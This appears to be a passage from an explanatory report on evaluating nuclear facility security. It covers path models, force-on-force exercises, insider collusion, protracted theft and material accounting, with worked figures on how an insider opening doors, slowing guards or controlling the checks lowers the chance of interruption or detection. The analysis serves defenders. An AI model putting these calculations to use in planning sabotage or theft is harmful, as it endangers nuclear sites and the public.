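By 2007, US analysts were turning paths into full scenarios and simulating them. A scenario can include several teams, an insider, or an attempt to keep the guards away from the target. It also lets analysts reject attacks whose steps are plausible only individually, since a team might manage one very difficult task, but a plan that needs a long series of them is much less credible.

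The extra detail limits how many attacks analysts can examine. Sandia National Laboratories bases its overall judgment on a few specific scenarios and does not try to find the worst one. Path analysis covers far more routes, so it can help analysts choose where to begin. But once a site has strengthened its weakest path, that path may be a poor basis for a scenario, because attackers would have less reason to choose it.

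Analysts can play out a scenario on a map, in a tabletop exercise, or in a computer simulation. Tabletop exercises are good for examining decisions, but a single scenario may take hours and the results are qualitative. Snell and colleagues report that two tabletop methods could give very different estimates of P_N for the same scenario. Computer simulations can repeat a fight many times and record it in full. When people control the two sides, though, the result depends partly on who is playing, and according to Sandia's course, a skilled computer gamer can sometimes beat a better military tactician.

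More elaborate software doesn't necessarily remove the assumptions of a path model. Of four simulation programs that Snell and colleagues compared, two still used fixed values for delay and detection. McCrory and colleagues criticize current simulations for failing to represent changes during an attack. They built a model in which events can differ from run to run, and ran an invented attack 100,000 times to compare combinations of guards and equipment. That many runs make the random error very small, but they can't show whether real guards would behave like the simulated ones.

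### What force-on-force exercises can validate

In the NRC's force-on-force inspections, inspectors first study the plant's defenses and run tabletop drills. They then design attacks to probe possible weaknesses, with help from active-duty members of US Special Operations Command. A mock attack force tries to reach and "destroy" enough equipment to damage the reactor core or spent fuel. The attackers and the guards in the exercise use simulated weapons, while a second group of guards continues to protect the plant.

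The latest published results are in the NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors*, which covers 2025. The agency carried out 18 inspections, 17 at power plants and one at a facility that handles weapons-usable nuclear material. They included 33 exercises, with these results:

| Result | Exercises |
|---|---|
| Effective | 30 |
| Marginal | 1 |
| Ineffective | 2 |
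| Indeterminate | 0 |

The NRC canceled three more exercises, two because of bad weather and one because of a lapse in government funding. "Marginal" means that the guards prevented the loss of a complete set of targets, but only after the attackers had put part of it out of action. "Ineffective" means that the site failed to carry out its protective strategy effectively. The NRC recorded eight ineffective exercises from 2018 through 2025, never more than two in a year. Each led to a "green" finding, the NRC's lowest grade, which indicates very low security significance.

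Reading 30 out of 33 as a P_E of 0.91 would be wrong because the exercises took place at different sites, with attacks chosen to test each site's possible weaknesses. Those attacks may be harder to stop than a typical one. On the other hand, the guards know to expect an attack.

The results are even weaker evidence about an individual plant. A plant that loses half of such attacks would still win two exercises in a row a quarter of the time. To show with 95% confidence that a plant would win at least 90% of such attacks, the NRC would need to see 29 wins without a loss. At two exercises every three years, that would take more than 40 years. Plants also run their own exercises annually, but their staff and defenses would change long before they reached 29. Sandia National Laboratories therefore treats force-on-force exercises as training or validation, and doesn't expect a handful to produce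 a reliable P_N.

An exercise can still show that part of a model is wrong. If guards take five minutes to reach their positions instead of the planned three, the analyst needs a new response time. A failed radio call or a misunderstood order may reveal a problem missing from the model. But because the explosives are simulated, an exercise can't confirm how long a wall would delay real attackers. It also can't establish how often a sensor fails over several years. The NRC keeps the details of the exercises secret, so outsiders can't compare a plant's calculated P_I with its exercise results.

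Future results may be harder to compare with these. The NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026) approves the move to plant-led exercises after 2028, gives operators a larger role in designing the attacks, and sets NRC-run inspections at one exercise each. It also changes how inspectors describe outcomes, to emphasize learning and correcting weaknesses. If performance declines significantly, the staff must adjust their oversight promptly. In the Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence*, Edwin Lyman, the group's director of nuclear power safety, calls the planned plant-led exercise a "stage-managed event" and warns of conflicts of interest. A win would be weaker evidence than one against an independent opponent, because an operator that helps write the attack and runs the exercise has an interest in passing.

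### Comparing designs

Defenders of path models can reply that the models were never meant to predict the outcome of an attack. Sandia National Laboratories describes P_I as "a relative ranking among paths" and tells analysts to use it as a measure of effectiveness only after confirming the results in field tests and estimating P_N.

This is a good defense when the differences are large. In the EASI sabotage example, a better camera more than doubled P_I, while a perfect outer-door sensor barely changed it. The inputs would have to be badly wrong to reverse that ranking.

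Comparisons are less reliable when the results are close. In the pump example, better detection at the outer door beat more delay at the pump by only 0.910 to 0.892. These figures assume a 0.7 chance that somebody hears the attackers at the wall. If the true chance is above 0.75, the extra delay becomes the better choice, and an analyst would struggle to estimate that chance so precisely.

Comparing designs by their calculated P_I can still reveal poor spending. Ozkutuk and Chirayath priced the sensors in their simulated designs and found that about $19,000 could buy a P_I of 0.98, while a badly chosen set costing $28,000 might give only 0.6. The prices are rough because the researchers multiplied suppliers' list prices by five to allow for nuclear-grade equipment, but such a large difference would probably remain with more accurate prices.

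However, regulators need more than a ranking because they have to decide whether a site is good enough. Sandia's course has students check a design against a required P_I of 0.94, and teaches that national authorities typically set a minimum P_E for a license. A model that reliably identifies the better of two designs may still be wrong about whether each meets the required minimum.

The same problem arises when a plant wants to reduce its defenses. Yadav and colleagues used simulation to identify the least useful guard posts and concluded that a hypothetical plant could remove four before the attackers' chance of success rose above its original level. An error that affects both versions of the plant equally may cancel out in this comparison. But if the smaller guard force is acceptable only because operators can use emergency equipment after an attack, an overestimate of how well they would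 use it won't cancel out, and the plant will have replaced guards with protection it doesn't have.

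## What changes when an insider helps outside attackers?

The pump example's P_I of 0.64 assumes that the doors are locked, the sensors are on, and the guards set off as soon as they hear the alarm. An insider working with the attackers may be able to change any of these on the night of the attack. Analysts account for this by changing the values in the outsider model that the insider could affect, then recalculating P_I. These values may be the probability of detection, the delay, the response time or the number of guards who respond. Sandia National Laboratories has no separate path model for this case.

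### Help that is only information

Information from a passive insider changes none of the model's values. It doesn't change the site's rating either, because multipath tools already assume that the attackers know the site's defenses and take the weakest path.

Real attackers usually know less about a site than path analysis assumes, but an insider can tell them what they don't know. Suppose a site has three routes to a target, with P_I values of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.64. Attackers who pick a route at random face an average P_I of 0.78. Once an insider has described the site, they take the 0.64 route. The site is then in more danger, but its rating of 0.64 already assumed that attackers would take the weakest route. How much the information helps attackers depends on how much P_I varies between routes. In Ozkutuk and Chirayath's simulation, going from a random route to the weakest one lowered the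 average P_I only from 0.86 to 0.83.

Sandia's course therefore says that passive help needs little analysis and that the goal is to prevent it. That is reasonable if the analyst has also modeled the site at its weakest time. In one course exercise, a detector inside the building has a P_D of 0.9 but is off during normal working days. A model of the site at night would count that detector, but an insider could tell the attackers to come during the day. More staff would be around to notice them, so the site might still be safer by day, but the analyst has to model both cases to find out.

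### Help that changes the model's values

An active insider can do more by interfering with sensors. If the insider disables the sensor on the pump site's outer door, P_I falls from 0.64 to 0.10, because only the fence sensor can still alert the guards in time. If the insider halves the door's chance of detection, to 0.3, P_I falls to 0.37. The same interference at the wall or the inner door would make no difference, since an alarm from either already comes too late.

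Delay matters mainly on the part of the path after the critical detection point. In the course's example, an insider with keys can remove the delay of any lock he or she can open. An open door may also remove detection if its sensor responds to force and the attackers walk through, so the analyst has to decide whether the insider's act changes only delay or both delay and detection.

An insider can also slow the guards or reduce their number. Fewer guards are less likely to win the fight, which lowers P_N, and losing a guard can also lower P_I. At the hypothetical facility in the previous section, the fourth guard arrives after 60 seconds and the fifth after three minutes. If stopping the attackers takes four guards, P_I in the pump example is 0.892. If an insider sends one of the first four elsewhere, the fifth guard becomes the fourth to arrive, after three minutes, and P_I falls to 0.64.

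The insider could plausibly be a guard. In a study of commercial industry that Sandia National Laboratories cites, security staff made up about 41% of the insiders who acted against their own facilities. There is too little data on nuclear cases to calculate a comparable figure.

### An open door and a slow response

Some kinds of help appear harmless until they are combined. Suppose an insider leaves the pump site's inner door open, which removes 84 seconds of delay. Suppose also that the insider slows the guards by 30 seconds, from 120 to 150. Applying VEASI's rule to each change, and then to both, gives these results:

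| Insider's help | Time left after the outer door (seconds) | Response time (seconds) | Critical detection point | P_I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 224 | 120 | Outer door | 0.64 |
| Inner door open | 140 | 120 | Outer door | 0.64 |
| Guards slowed | 224 | 150 | Outer door | 0.64 |
| Both | 140 | 150 | Fence | 0.10 |

Without an insider, detection at the outer door leaves the guards 104 seconds to spare. The open door removes 84 of those seconds and the slower response removes 30. The guards can still arrive in time after either loss alone, but the two total 114 seconds, 10 more than the margin. The critical detection point therefore moves back to the fence, where the sensor detects only one intruder in ten.

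P_I then stays at 0.10 until the attackers gain enough time that the fence alarm also comes too late. If the insider opened both doors and slowed the guards, the attackers would have 140 seconds of work left after the fence and the guards would need 150 seconds to respond, so P_I would be zero even if every sensor worked.

An analyst who tested each kind of help separately would conclude that neither matters. Testing combinations takes more work, since ten possible kinds of help can combine in 1,023 ways, and each combination may make a different path the weakest. The course's multipath program, PANL, provides a quicker warning by listing, next to P_I, the time the guards have to spare on the weakest path. If two sites both have a P_I of 0.64, the one with 104 seconds to spare can withstand a good deal of help to the attackers, while the one with five seconds to spare could lose most of its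 P_I if a single cupboard is left unlocked.

The drop is sudden partly because VEASI uses a hard cutoff, which EASI would smooth out. The EASI figures here treat 120 and 150 seconds as average response times and assume that every alarm reaches the guards. They also assume that all times have a standard deviation of 30% of their average, as in the course's exercises. EASI then gives the pump site a P_I of 0.71 without an insider. The open door lowers it to about 0.45, the slower response to 0.62, and both together to 0.32. An analyst using EASI would therefore have seen the risk from the open door. With only 20 seconds to spare after an alarm at the outer door, the guards arrive late about a third of the time.

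### Two open locks at a research reactor

Hawila and Chirayath (2016), in *Nuclear Security Risk Analysis*, modeled an attack on an invented five-megawatt research reactor fueled with highly enriched uranium. They used an adversary sequence diagram to choose a route that avoids the guards at the main entrance. The attackers cross the fence, go through a loading door, a metal vehicle gate and an inner door, and destroy a pump. The guards need 75 seconds to respond. EASI gives a P_I of 0.97 when all the locks work.

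The modified analysis represents an insider by setting the delay at the loading door and the vehicle gate to zero and leaving the detection probabilities unchanged. This lowered the probability of interruption (P_I) to 0.68.

The fall occurs because opening both locks leaves the attackers with less work to do after they are detected. They have 87 seconds of work left once they are over the fence and 72 when they reach the loading door, while the guards need 75 seconds to respond. The sensors at the loading door and the gate are good, with detection probabilities of 0.8 and 0.96, but guards who respond to them now arrive too late more often than not. Most of the protection comes from the fence sensor, and even its alarm leaves the guards little time to spare. Their margin on this route was already only 10 seconds before the insider helped.

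A fall from 0.97 to 0.68 may not sound disastrous, but the attackers' chance of avoiding interruption rises from 3% to 32%. Charlton and Hawila (2015), in *Nuclear Security Risk Evaluation Using Adversary Pathway Analysis Methodology*, give a formula that shows what this does to risk:

R = P_A × (1 − P_I × P_N) × C

Here P_A is the probability that somebody attacks along the path (EASI uses the same symbol for the probability of an alarm), and C is the harm if the attack succeeds. If the guards always win when they arrive in time, and P_A and C stay the same, the insider's help multiplies the risk by more than ten.

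P_A would probably be lower for an attack with insider help, because the attackers first have to find a willing insider and then keep the plan secret. If that makes such attacks a hundred times rarer, they contribute less to the total risk than attacks by outsiders alone. P_A is the hardest number in the formula to estimate. Sandia National Laboratories considers the effect of preventive measures such as background checks difficult, if not impossible, to quantify, though it still recommends them.

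Most of the remedies Hawila and Chirayath propose target P_A: background checks, training, programs that monitor employees' reliability, and a strong security culture. A few would protect P_I directly. Under a two-person rule, nobody may work alone in a sensitive area, so an insider would need either a partner or an inattentive colleague. Hidden sensors help because insiders can't disable or describe sensors they don't know about.

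The 0.68 is best treated as an upper limit on the site's rating with this insider. Hawila and Chirayath examined one route and did not search the diagram again with the locks open, so another route may be even weaker. They also assumed that the sensors at the open doors would work as well as before. The effect of this assumption is limited because alarms from those doors already come too late in most cases.

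### What the average leaves out

An insider can weaken a protection without removing it completely. *Insider Intervention Model in the Sabotage Attack Scenario* (Andiwijayakusuma, Asmoro and colleagues, 2024) compares partial and total losses of protection at a hypothetical Indonesian research reactor. Its "elimination" model follows an earlier program, MAPPS, which represented an insider by setting a delay to zero. Its "reduction" model replaces a value with a random one between almost nothing and its normal level. For example, a fence that normally takes 480 seconds to cross might take anywhere from 1 to 480.

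The weakest path without an insider had an average P_I of 0.806, just above the study's minimum of 0.80 for an effective site. Each kind of help was then tested in 100,000 simulated attacks along this path. In every run, the program picked one protection layer at random and changed either its detection or its delay.

| Insider's effect on one layer | Average P_I | Share of runs with P_I below 0.6 |
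|---|---|---|
| Detection reduced | 0.795 | 0% |
| Detection eliminated | 0.783 | 0.04% |
| Delay reduced | 0.767 | 5.3% |
| Delay eliminated | 0.719 | 10.0% |

The average losses are about 1 to 9 percentage points. Even the smallest loss takes this site below its minimum of 0.80, though only because the site started so close to it. The last column is more worrying because, when the insider eliminated a delay, P_I was below 0.6 in one run in ten and only about 0.2 in some runs.

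These averages can mislead because they include many runs in which the insider helped at a layer where help has little effect. In the pump example, removing the delay from one of the five tasks at a time leaves P_I at 0.64 for four of them but lowers it to 0.10 for the wall. The average is 0.53, which matches none of the five results. Attackers who understood the site would ask for help where it would lower P_I most, so the site should worry about the 0.10 if an insider could actually remove the wall's delay.

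Andiwijayakusuma and colleagues conclude that designers should pay more attention to insiders who interfere with delay. That fits their site, probably because the path has several useful sensors. If an insider disables one sensor, the others still work, but removing a long delay can make several alarms come too late. The conclusion doesn't apply to every site. At the pump site, disabling the outer-door sensor weakens protection as much as removing the wall.

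Their path also stayed the same throughout. It was the weakest path before the insider interfered, but another may have become weaker in some runs, which would make the true losses larger. *Stochastic multi path vulnerability assessment* (2026) criticizes traditional EASI analysis on similar grounds, for holding the critical detection point fixed and missing weaknesses on other paths. It proposes simulating many paths and letting that point move. This matters particularly for insider help, because much of the damage an insider does comes from moving the critical detection point.

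### Does a powerful enough insider defeat every site?

A critic could object that the result depends entirely on what the analyst assumes the insider can do. An insider who can silence every sensor reduces P_I to zero at any site, however many fences it has. The calculation would then be useless for choosing between designs, and an operator could reasonably question spending money on any of them.

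A Sandia National Laboratories course tells analysts to assume only credible knowledge and capability, and warns them not to create "super-insiders". Analysts start from the jobs people do. The course's hypothetical reactor has 30 categories of staff and visitors. Only four of these categories, totaling 17 people per shift, may enter the plutonium vault without an escort, and a two-person rule applies there too. Reactor operators may enter the reactor hall but not the vault. Analysts group people with the same access, authority and knowledge, then work out which values each group could change.

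At the pump site, this rules out the worst single loss of delay, because that delay comes from a wall, which an insider can't unlock. An open inner door and a 30-second slower response are more believable. The table below applies that combination to the improved designs from the earlier comparison, assuming that all the sensors still work.

| Design | P_I without an insider | P_I with inner door open and guards 30 seconds slower |
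|---|---|---|
| Original site | 0.640 | 0.100 |
| Response cut to 40 seconds | 0.892 | 0.640 |
| Pump delay raised to 50 seconds | 0.892 | 0.640 |
| Outer-door detection raised to 0.9 | 0.910 | 0.100 |
| All three | 0.997 | 0.910 |

The objection therefore fails against an insider with limited powers. The same help that badly weakens the original site's protection leaves the fully improved site with a P_I of 0.910. Testing against an insider can also change the choice of upgrade. The better door sensor is narrowly the best single improvement without an insider, but it adds nothing with one because its alarm comes 10 seconds too late. The extra 30 seconds at the pump keep P_I at 0.640, because the guards still get that time when the inner door is open.

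The opposite mistake is to dismiss too many scenarios as incredible. According to the course, investigators found that operating staff and guards had together stolen a 270-kilogram fuel assembly from the Ignalina power plant in Lithuania in 1992. An analyst who allowed for only one insider would have missed that combination. *Scenarios of Insider Threats to Japan's Nuclear Facilities and Materials* argues that truly effective protection against insiders is difficult to achieve, and describes how a saboteur shut a Belgian plant for months by draining the lubricant from its turbine. The saboteur had not been identified when the paper was published. That case involved no known outside attackers, but some people suspect that the intruders at South Africa's Pelindaba site in 2007 had inside help.

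Experts also disagree about how much knowledge analysts should assume an insider has. Sandia's course calls for credible knowledge, while Duggan and Scharmer tell analysts to assume that anyone with access knows enough to do harm. Duggan and Scharmer's assumption seems safer for attacks with outside help, because the outsiders can supply what the insider doesn't know, and the path model already assumes they are fully informed. Limits on an insider's access and authority deserve more weight than limits on knowledge, because a site can check who holds which keys and who can give orders to the guards. Since a lock offers little protection if everyone borrows the same key, the site should also check whether these limits match what people actually do.

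When the inputs are this uncertain, a rougher rating may reflect that uncertainty better than a P_I with three decimal places. Kovtunov (2025), in *A graded approach and criteria for hostile acts*, rates the protection of research reactors on a five-step scale from very low to very high, using one method for outsiders, another for insiders, and a combination of the two for collusion. Analysts still need to test combinations when they use a rough scale, because on any scale the pump site would rate equally well with only the door open or only the guards slowed, but much worse with both.

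The studies may also overstate the insider's power, because neither Hawila and Chirayath nor Andiwijayakusuma and colleagues include any chance that the site notices the tampering itself. A patrol may find the open door, or an automatic test may reveal a dead sensor. If the pump site had a 0.5 chance of discovering the tampering and stopping the attack before it began, its overall chance of stopping or interrupting the attackers would rise from 0.10 to 0.55.

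## Why is timely detection weak against an insider acting alone?

The insiders in the previous section helped outsiders, who still had to cross a fence and break through doors. An employee acting alone may not have to do either. Suppose a pump room worker in the earlier example decides to destroy the pump. The worker's badge opens the gate and the doors, so the entry looks routine and the locks cause no delay. The outsiders faced 314 seconds of work, but the worker faces only the last 20, at the pump itself. The guards need 120 seconds to respond, so P_I is zero even if a colleague raises the alarm as soon as the damage begins.

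The analyst can represent this in an ordinary path model. Duggan and Scharmer explain that the analyst enters zero for both detection and delay wherever the insider has normal access. Elsewhere, the insider needs an outsider's methods or a second insider's help, so the outsider's values apply. Fewer people should have access at each layer closer to the target, and those who can touch the material or equipment are the hardest to guard against.

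Access also gives the insider control over timing. An outsider's attack usually runs without a break from the first intrusion, but an insider can take one step and wait, perhaps a month, for better conditions before taking the next. Sandia National Laboratories notes that insiders can also use tools already at their workplace and test the defenses by making what look like innocent mistakes. A long pause between steps would give guards enough time to respond, but only if somebody recognized the first step as part of an attack.

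### Sabotage from the control room

Sandia's course works through an example in which an insider sabotages a reactor from its control room. The insider must enter the protected area (layer 1), then the control room (layer 2), and then interfere with the controls despite alarms, cameras and colleagues (layer 3). For each of five groups of people, the analyst estimates the chance of detection at each layer, then combines the three figures as VEASI does for several sensors.

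The last column below is an addition to the course's table. It leaves out layer 3 to show what remains if an alarm at the controls comes too late.

| Insider | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Combined | Layers 1 and 2 only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.91 | 0.10 |
| Operator | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Technician | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Guard | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
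| Visitor | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.995 | 0.95 |

The visitor faces nearly the same defenses as an outsider. The operator belongs in the control room, so nothing they do at the first two layers is suspicious, and the overall probability of detection is only 0.10. That figure assumes the operator is willing to use force against colleagues. Every other option the course lists for the operator at the last layer has a detection probability of at least 0.7, so the site is much better protected against a nonviolent operator.

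The manager and the guard both have a combined detection probability of 0.91, but the site is much better protected against the guard. A guard has no routine reason to enter the control room and will probably attract attention at the door. People expect to see a manager there, so the manager is unlikely to be detected before reaching the controls. If an alarm at that point is too late, the probability of timely detection is 0.90 for the guard and 0.10 for the manager.

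The course has students assume that P_I equals the combined probability of detection for a nonviolent insider, and that P_N is 1.0 because such a person generally gives up when confronted. These assumptions are reasonable for theft, because guards can hold the exits, but too generous for sabotage, where according to the course guards may not reach the saboteur before the damage is done. The combined figures are therefore upper limits on P_I. A P_N of 1.0 is also wrong for the violent operator. Sandia National Laboratories' *Developing Vulnerable Paths and Worst-Case Scenarios* (2007), part of a separate course on insiders, gives a lone guard only a 0.15 chance against an armed insider with the advantage of surprise.

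### Doel 4

On 5 August 2014, a saboteur at Belgium's Doel 4 nuclear plant opened a valve meant to empty the turbine's lubricating oil into an emergency tank during a fire. According to VRT NWS's *Enquiry into Doel 4 sabotage centres on terrorism*, about 65,000 liters ran out in 37 minutes, and repairs would cost an estimated 30 million euros. Alarms sounded, but BRF, Belgium's German-language public broadcaster, reports that the turbine's shaft seized before the plant could stop the turbine. The reactor shut down automatically. The turbine is in the non-nuclear part of the plant, so this sabotage would not count as a success under a standard that considers only damage to the reactor core.

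In a path model, the saboteur's task ended when the valve opened, so guards who set off at the first alarm would have found nobody to interrupt. But the damage took longer than opening the valve, and staff who learned of it early enough could have closed the valve or stopped the turbine. In such a case, the critical detection point comes after the saboteur's last action, and the response force is the plant operators. An alarm triggered by the valve's movement gives them more time than one triggered by low oil.

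The evidence that an insider caused the leak at Doel 4 is strong but circumstantial. The Belgian nuclear regulator concluded that the leak "probably resulted from a voluntary manual intervention", according to Nuclear Engineering International (2014). World Nuclear News' *Doel 4 shuts down after worker action* (2014) reports that the valve was undamaged. The operator, Electrabel, said no outsiders had got into the plant. Power Engineering's *Electrabel confirms Doel 4 nuclear power plant sabotage* (2014) notes that the company declined to say whether an employee could have caused the leak on purpose. One official told VRT NWS that somebody had probably prepared the act for a long time. The criminal investigation ended inconclusively after seven years. If investigators can't identify the saboteur, the site can't be sure it has removed that person's access.

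An ordinary test can sometimes find damage before it matters. In December 1997, staff at the McGuire nuclear station in the United States tested the seals on a reactor's air locks before restarting it and found that somebody had cut all eight, according to Sandia National Laboratories. The reactor did not yet need the seals, so detection was timely even though no guard or intrusion sensor had detected the tampering. Such tampering was once fairly common. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* cites an NRC study that counted 32 possibly deliberate damaging acts at 24 US reactors and construction sites from 1974 to 1980, most of them attributed to insiders.

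### Abrupt and protracted theft

A thief can take the whole target quantity at once, which analysts call abrupt theft, or take it in small amounts, which they call protracted theft. A saboteur usually doesn't have this choice.

In January 1979, a temporary worker at a nuclear fuel plant in Wilmington, North Carolina, committed an abrupt theft. According to Sandia National Laboratories, he drove in with the night shift on a Friday, got past a badge check that should have stopped him, and left about an hour later with roughly 145 pounds of low-enriched uranium oxide. He had allegedly got past the same check before. On Monday, the plant's manager found an extortion letter at his door. While he was checking whether it was genuine, the accounting system independently showed that two containers were missing. The system had worked as intended, but the material had already been outside the plant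 for more than two days. The FBI arrested the worker that Thursday.

An ordinary timeline can represent an abrupt theft reasonably well, although the first "sensor" may be a person. In the insider course's example, a radiation-protection technician enters a storage bunker as part of normal work, hides a package and walks out with it. Sandia National Laboratories estimates that guards could intervene 140 to 380 seconds after a colleague notices. P_I is high at 140 seconds, because guards can respond in time if the colleague sees the package disappear, but it is zero at 380 seconds. Much of the difference comes from how long the colleague takes to realize what is happening and contact the guards. The guards may also go to the wrong place. Sending them all to the bunker makes sense against outsiders, but an insider may already be walking toward the exit.

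Protracted theft lowers the chance of detection on each occasion. The course supposes that a radiation detector at the exit has a 0.5 chance of noticing 500 grams of nuclear material but only a 0.05 chance of noticing 200. If each attempt is independent, the chance of catching the thief at least once in n attempts is:

P_D over n attempts = 1 − (1 − P_D per attempt)^n

The site would have a 0.75 chance of catching the thief if he removed a kilogram in two trips, but only a 0.23 chance if he took five. The formula might overstate the chance for five trips, because if the detector is not sensitive enough for 200 grams, it will miss the fifth trip for the same reason it missed the first.

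More trips also mean more chances to make a mistake. In another of the course's examples, an insider moves small amounts to a hiding place on the site and removes it all at once at the end. Colleagues have a 0.05 chance of noticing at each of two steps per attempt. If the insider needs five attempts, P_I is 0.37 when guards take 150 seconds to respond and 0.40 when they take 90. If the insider needs ten, P_I is 0.62 and 0.64 for the same response times.

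The guards' speed therefore hardly matters in protracted theft, whereas it decided the outcome of the abrupt theft. This follows from the course's assumption that an insider who has not yet collected the full quantity will give up when noticed, so detection alone is enough until the final attempt. A site worried about protracted theft should look for more ways to notice it, and has less reason to pay for faster guards.

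### Accounting checks as sensors

A protracted theft takes months, so a site's material control and accounting (MC&A) may detect it while it is under way. MC&A comprises the measurements, records and checks that show whether nuclear material is where it should be. Standard path models mostly leave it out because a monthly inventory has no obvious place on a timeline measured in seconds. *Human Reliability-Based MC&A Methods for Evaluating the Effectiveness of Protecting Nuclear Material* (Durán and Wyss, 2011) adds MC&A to the analysis by treating each check as a sensor.

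The detection probabilities come from a 1983 handbook on human error in nuclear power plants, on the reasoning that looking for a missing container resembles looking for a valve in the wrong position. The handbook estimates that a person doing a routine check with written materials misses an error 10% of the time, which gives a P_D of 0.90. A person taking a special measurement, such as a physical inventory, misses 1% of errors. A second person who routinely checks a colleague's work as part of a two-person team misses half.

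The thief is then in a race against the checks. In the basic case, the insider has taken material from its proper place but hasn't yet moved it past the next protection layer. Detection is timely if a check finds the loss first. An alert also puts the site on the lookout, which improves the odds of catching the thief at later layers. Over N days, the chance of timely detection is the sum, for every day n from 1 to N, of:

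(chance that a check first finds the loss on day n) × (chance that the material has not left before day n)

A daily check with only a 0.02 chance of noticing the loss would stop about a quarter of thefts if the thief were equally likely to move the material on any of 30 days. The first day contributes 0.02 to the probability of detection. The second contributes 0.98 × 0.02 × 29/30, or about 0.019, because the first check must have failed and the material must still be there. The 30 days add up to 0.258. If the material were still there through the whole month, the total would be 0.45.

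This result assumes that a check that failed yesterday is as likely as ever to succeed today. People don't work like that. Somebody who glanced at a shelf and saw nothing wrong will probably see nothing wrong tomorrow. Durán and Wyss represent this with a formula from the same handbook:

P(miss now | missed last time) = (1 + a × P) ÷ (a + 1)

P is the chance of missing the loss at the previous check, and a measures how independent the checks are, from zero for complete dependence to infinity for complete independence. Under this formula, each repeat check has a/(a + 1) times the previous check's chance of detecting the loss. With a = 6, for example, a detection chance of 0.02 on the first day falls to 0.017 on the second.

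| Dependence between checks | a | Share of the previous check's chance that remains | 30-day result, first check 0.02 | 30-day result, first check 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0 | None | 0.020 | 0.500 |
| High | 1 | 1/2 | 0.038 | 0.699 |
| Moderate | 6 | 6/7 | 0.106 | 0.939 |
| Low | 19 | 19/20 | 0.180 | 0.963 |
| Zero | Infinite | All | 0.258 | 0.967 |

Under high dependence, each day's chance of detection is half the previous day's, so daily checks would find the loss less than 4% of the time even if they continued forever and the material never moved. Using different people or different methods for the checks could raise the 30-day detection probability from 0.038 toward 0.258 without adding checks. The benefit is smaller for a good check, since one that starts at 0.99 ends between 0.990 and 0.999 whatever the dependence.

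Assuming that the insider is equally likely to leave on any day favors the defenders. An insider who could choose the day, and who was as well informed as the outsiders in multipath tools, would move the material at once and face only one check, with a 0.02 chance of detection. The 30-day figures are more realistic for someone who has to wait for an opportunity, such as a shipment or an unattended exit. Durán and Wyss recommend reducing the number of these opportunities, since each extra day of waiting exposes the thief to another check. They consider their method most useful for protracted theft and existing methods adequate for abrupt theft.

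### When the thief keeps the records

A more serious problem arises if the thief does the checks. In *Extended Probabilistic Path Analysis to Evaluate Operational Strategies to Mitigate Insider Adversaries*, Durán and Wyss modeled a site with two daily checks, one check every three days and one every 14 days. The same employee did both daily checks. They compared three arrangements for a theft through two protection layers, with up to five days at each layer.

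| Who does the two daily checks | Material recovered | Site on alert | Material lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One honest employee | 0.746 | 0.245 | 0.009 |
| The thief | 0.583 | 0.272 | 0.145 |
| The thief does one, an honest colleague the other | 0.743 | 0.248 | 0.009 |

When the thief does both checks, the chance of losing the material without an alert rises sixteenfold. The accounting system can then detect a loss only on every third day, when somebody else looks. Giving one of the two checks to a colleague returns the risk to its original level, and the site can do this without knowing that it has a thief. The 0.009 figure looks better than it is because an alert doesn't mean the material was recovered. In about a quarter of cases, the site knows that material is missing but has not recovered it.

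Leonid Smirnov was in the thief's position in this model. He was an engineer at Luch, a nuclear research institute near Moscow, where he weighed, recorded and handed out uranium enriched to 90%. Between May and September 1992 he stole about 1.5 kilograms of it. Hobbs and Moran (2015), in *Insider Threats*, estimate that he took it in 25 to 30 removals over three and a half months. The institute accepted losses of about 3% as unavoidable, and Smirnov kept his thefts within that allowance. He was allowed to handle the uranium alone, and the exits had no radiation detectors.

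In the formula for repeated attempts, the chance of detection per attempt was close to zero, so the total chance over all his trips was also close to zero. Even a poor exit detector, with an independent 0.05 chance of detecting him on each trip, would have given Luch a 72% to 79% chance of catching him over 25 to 30 trips.

Yuri Smirnov was caught by accident. He said in an interview for Frontline's *Yuri Smirnov* that police at a railway station arrested him because he was standing with neighbors they suspected of stealing batteries. Atomic Archive's *Information on Nuclear Smuggling Incidents* reports instead that police suspected him of stealing equipment from the Luch institute. In both accounts, the police were not looking for uranium and the institute had not noticed any missing. Most of what is known about his method comes from Smirnov himself, although investigators established the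 quantity of uranium. The US Congress's audit office, GAO (2002), lists the case among 20 incidents involving weapons-usable material.

In the same year, Russian agents broke up a group that had been stealing low-enriched uranium from the Chepetsk plant, where, as at Luch, the accounting left room for theft. Sandia National Laboratories reports that the plant's books tolerated a 4% loss. The agents seized 140 kilograms, and a later inventory found 300 kilograms missing. Camp, in *Lessons from a Real-Life Insider*, notes that the IAEA recommends basing loss limits on the amount needed for a nuclear weapon, and suggests that sites may want stricter ones. Smirnov's case supports this suggestion. By his own account, a bomb would have needed several times what he took, so a limit based on the amount needed for a weapon would not have exposed his theft either.

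### The two-person rule, and whether to put numbers on it

Camp thinks that a two-person rule, together with better physical security and security culture, would probably have helped to detect Smirnov's theft or prevented it. He waited until colleagues were on a smoking break or out of the room, and a working rule would not have left him alone. For such a rule, Sandia National Laboratories requires that the two people stay in full view of each other and that both be qualified enough to recognize an unauthorized act. An entry system can enforce part of this by refusing to open the door without two valid credentials, but it can't ensure that either person pays attention.

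Duggan and Scharmer describe a stronger version of the two-person rule, in which each person holds a separate key or code, does a different part of the task and checks the other's work. The second person then has less chance to look away. Still, Edwards, Scott and Rodger (2018), in *Insider Threat*, warn against relying too heavily on vetting and two-person rules. The theft of the Ignalina fuel assembly is a reason for caution, since a two-person rule offers little protection if both people are involved in the theft.

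Analysts disagree about how much protection such a rule provides. Durán and Wyss would assign a P_D of 0.50 to a routine check by a second person. Duggan and Scharmer, also at Sandia, argue that defenses against insiders depend heavily on administrative procedures, which nobody can test often enough to support a statistical estimate. Their method therefore produces neither a P_D nor a P_I.

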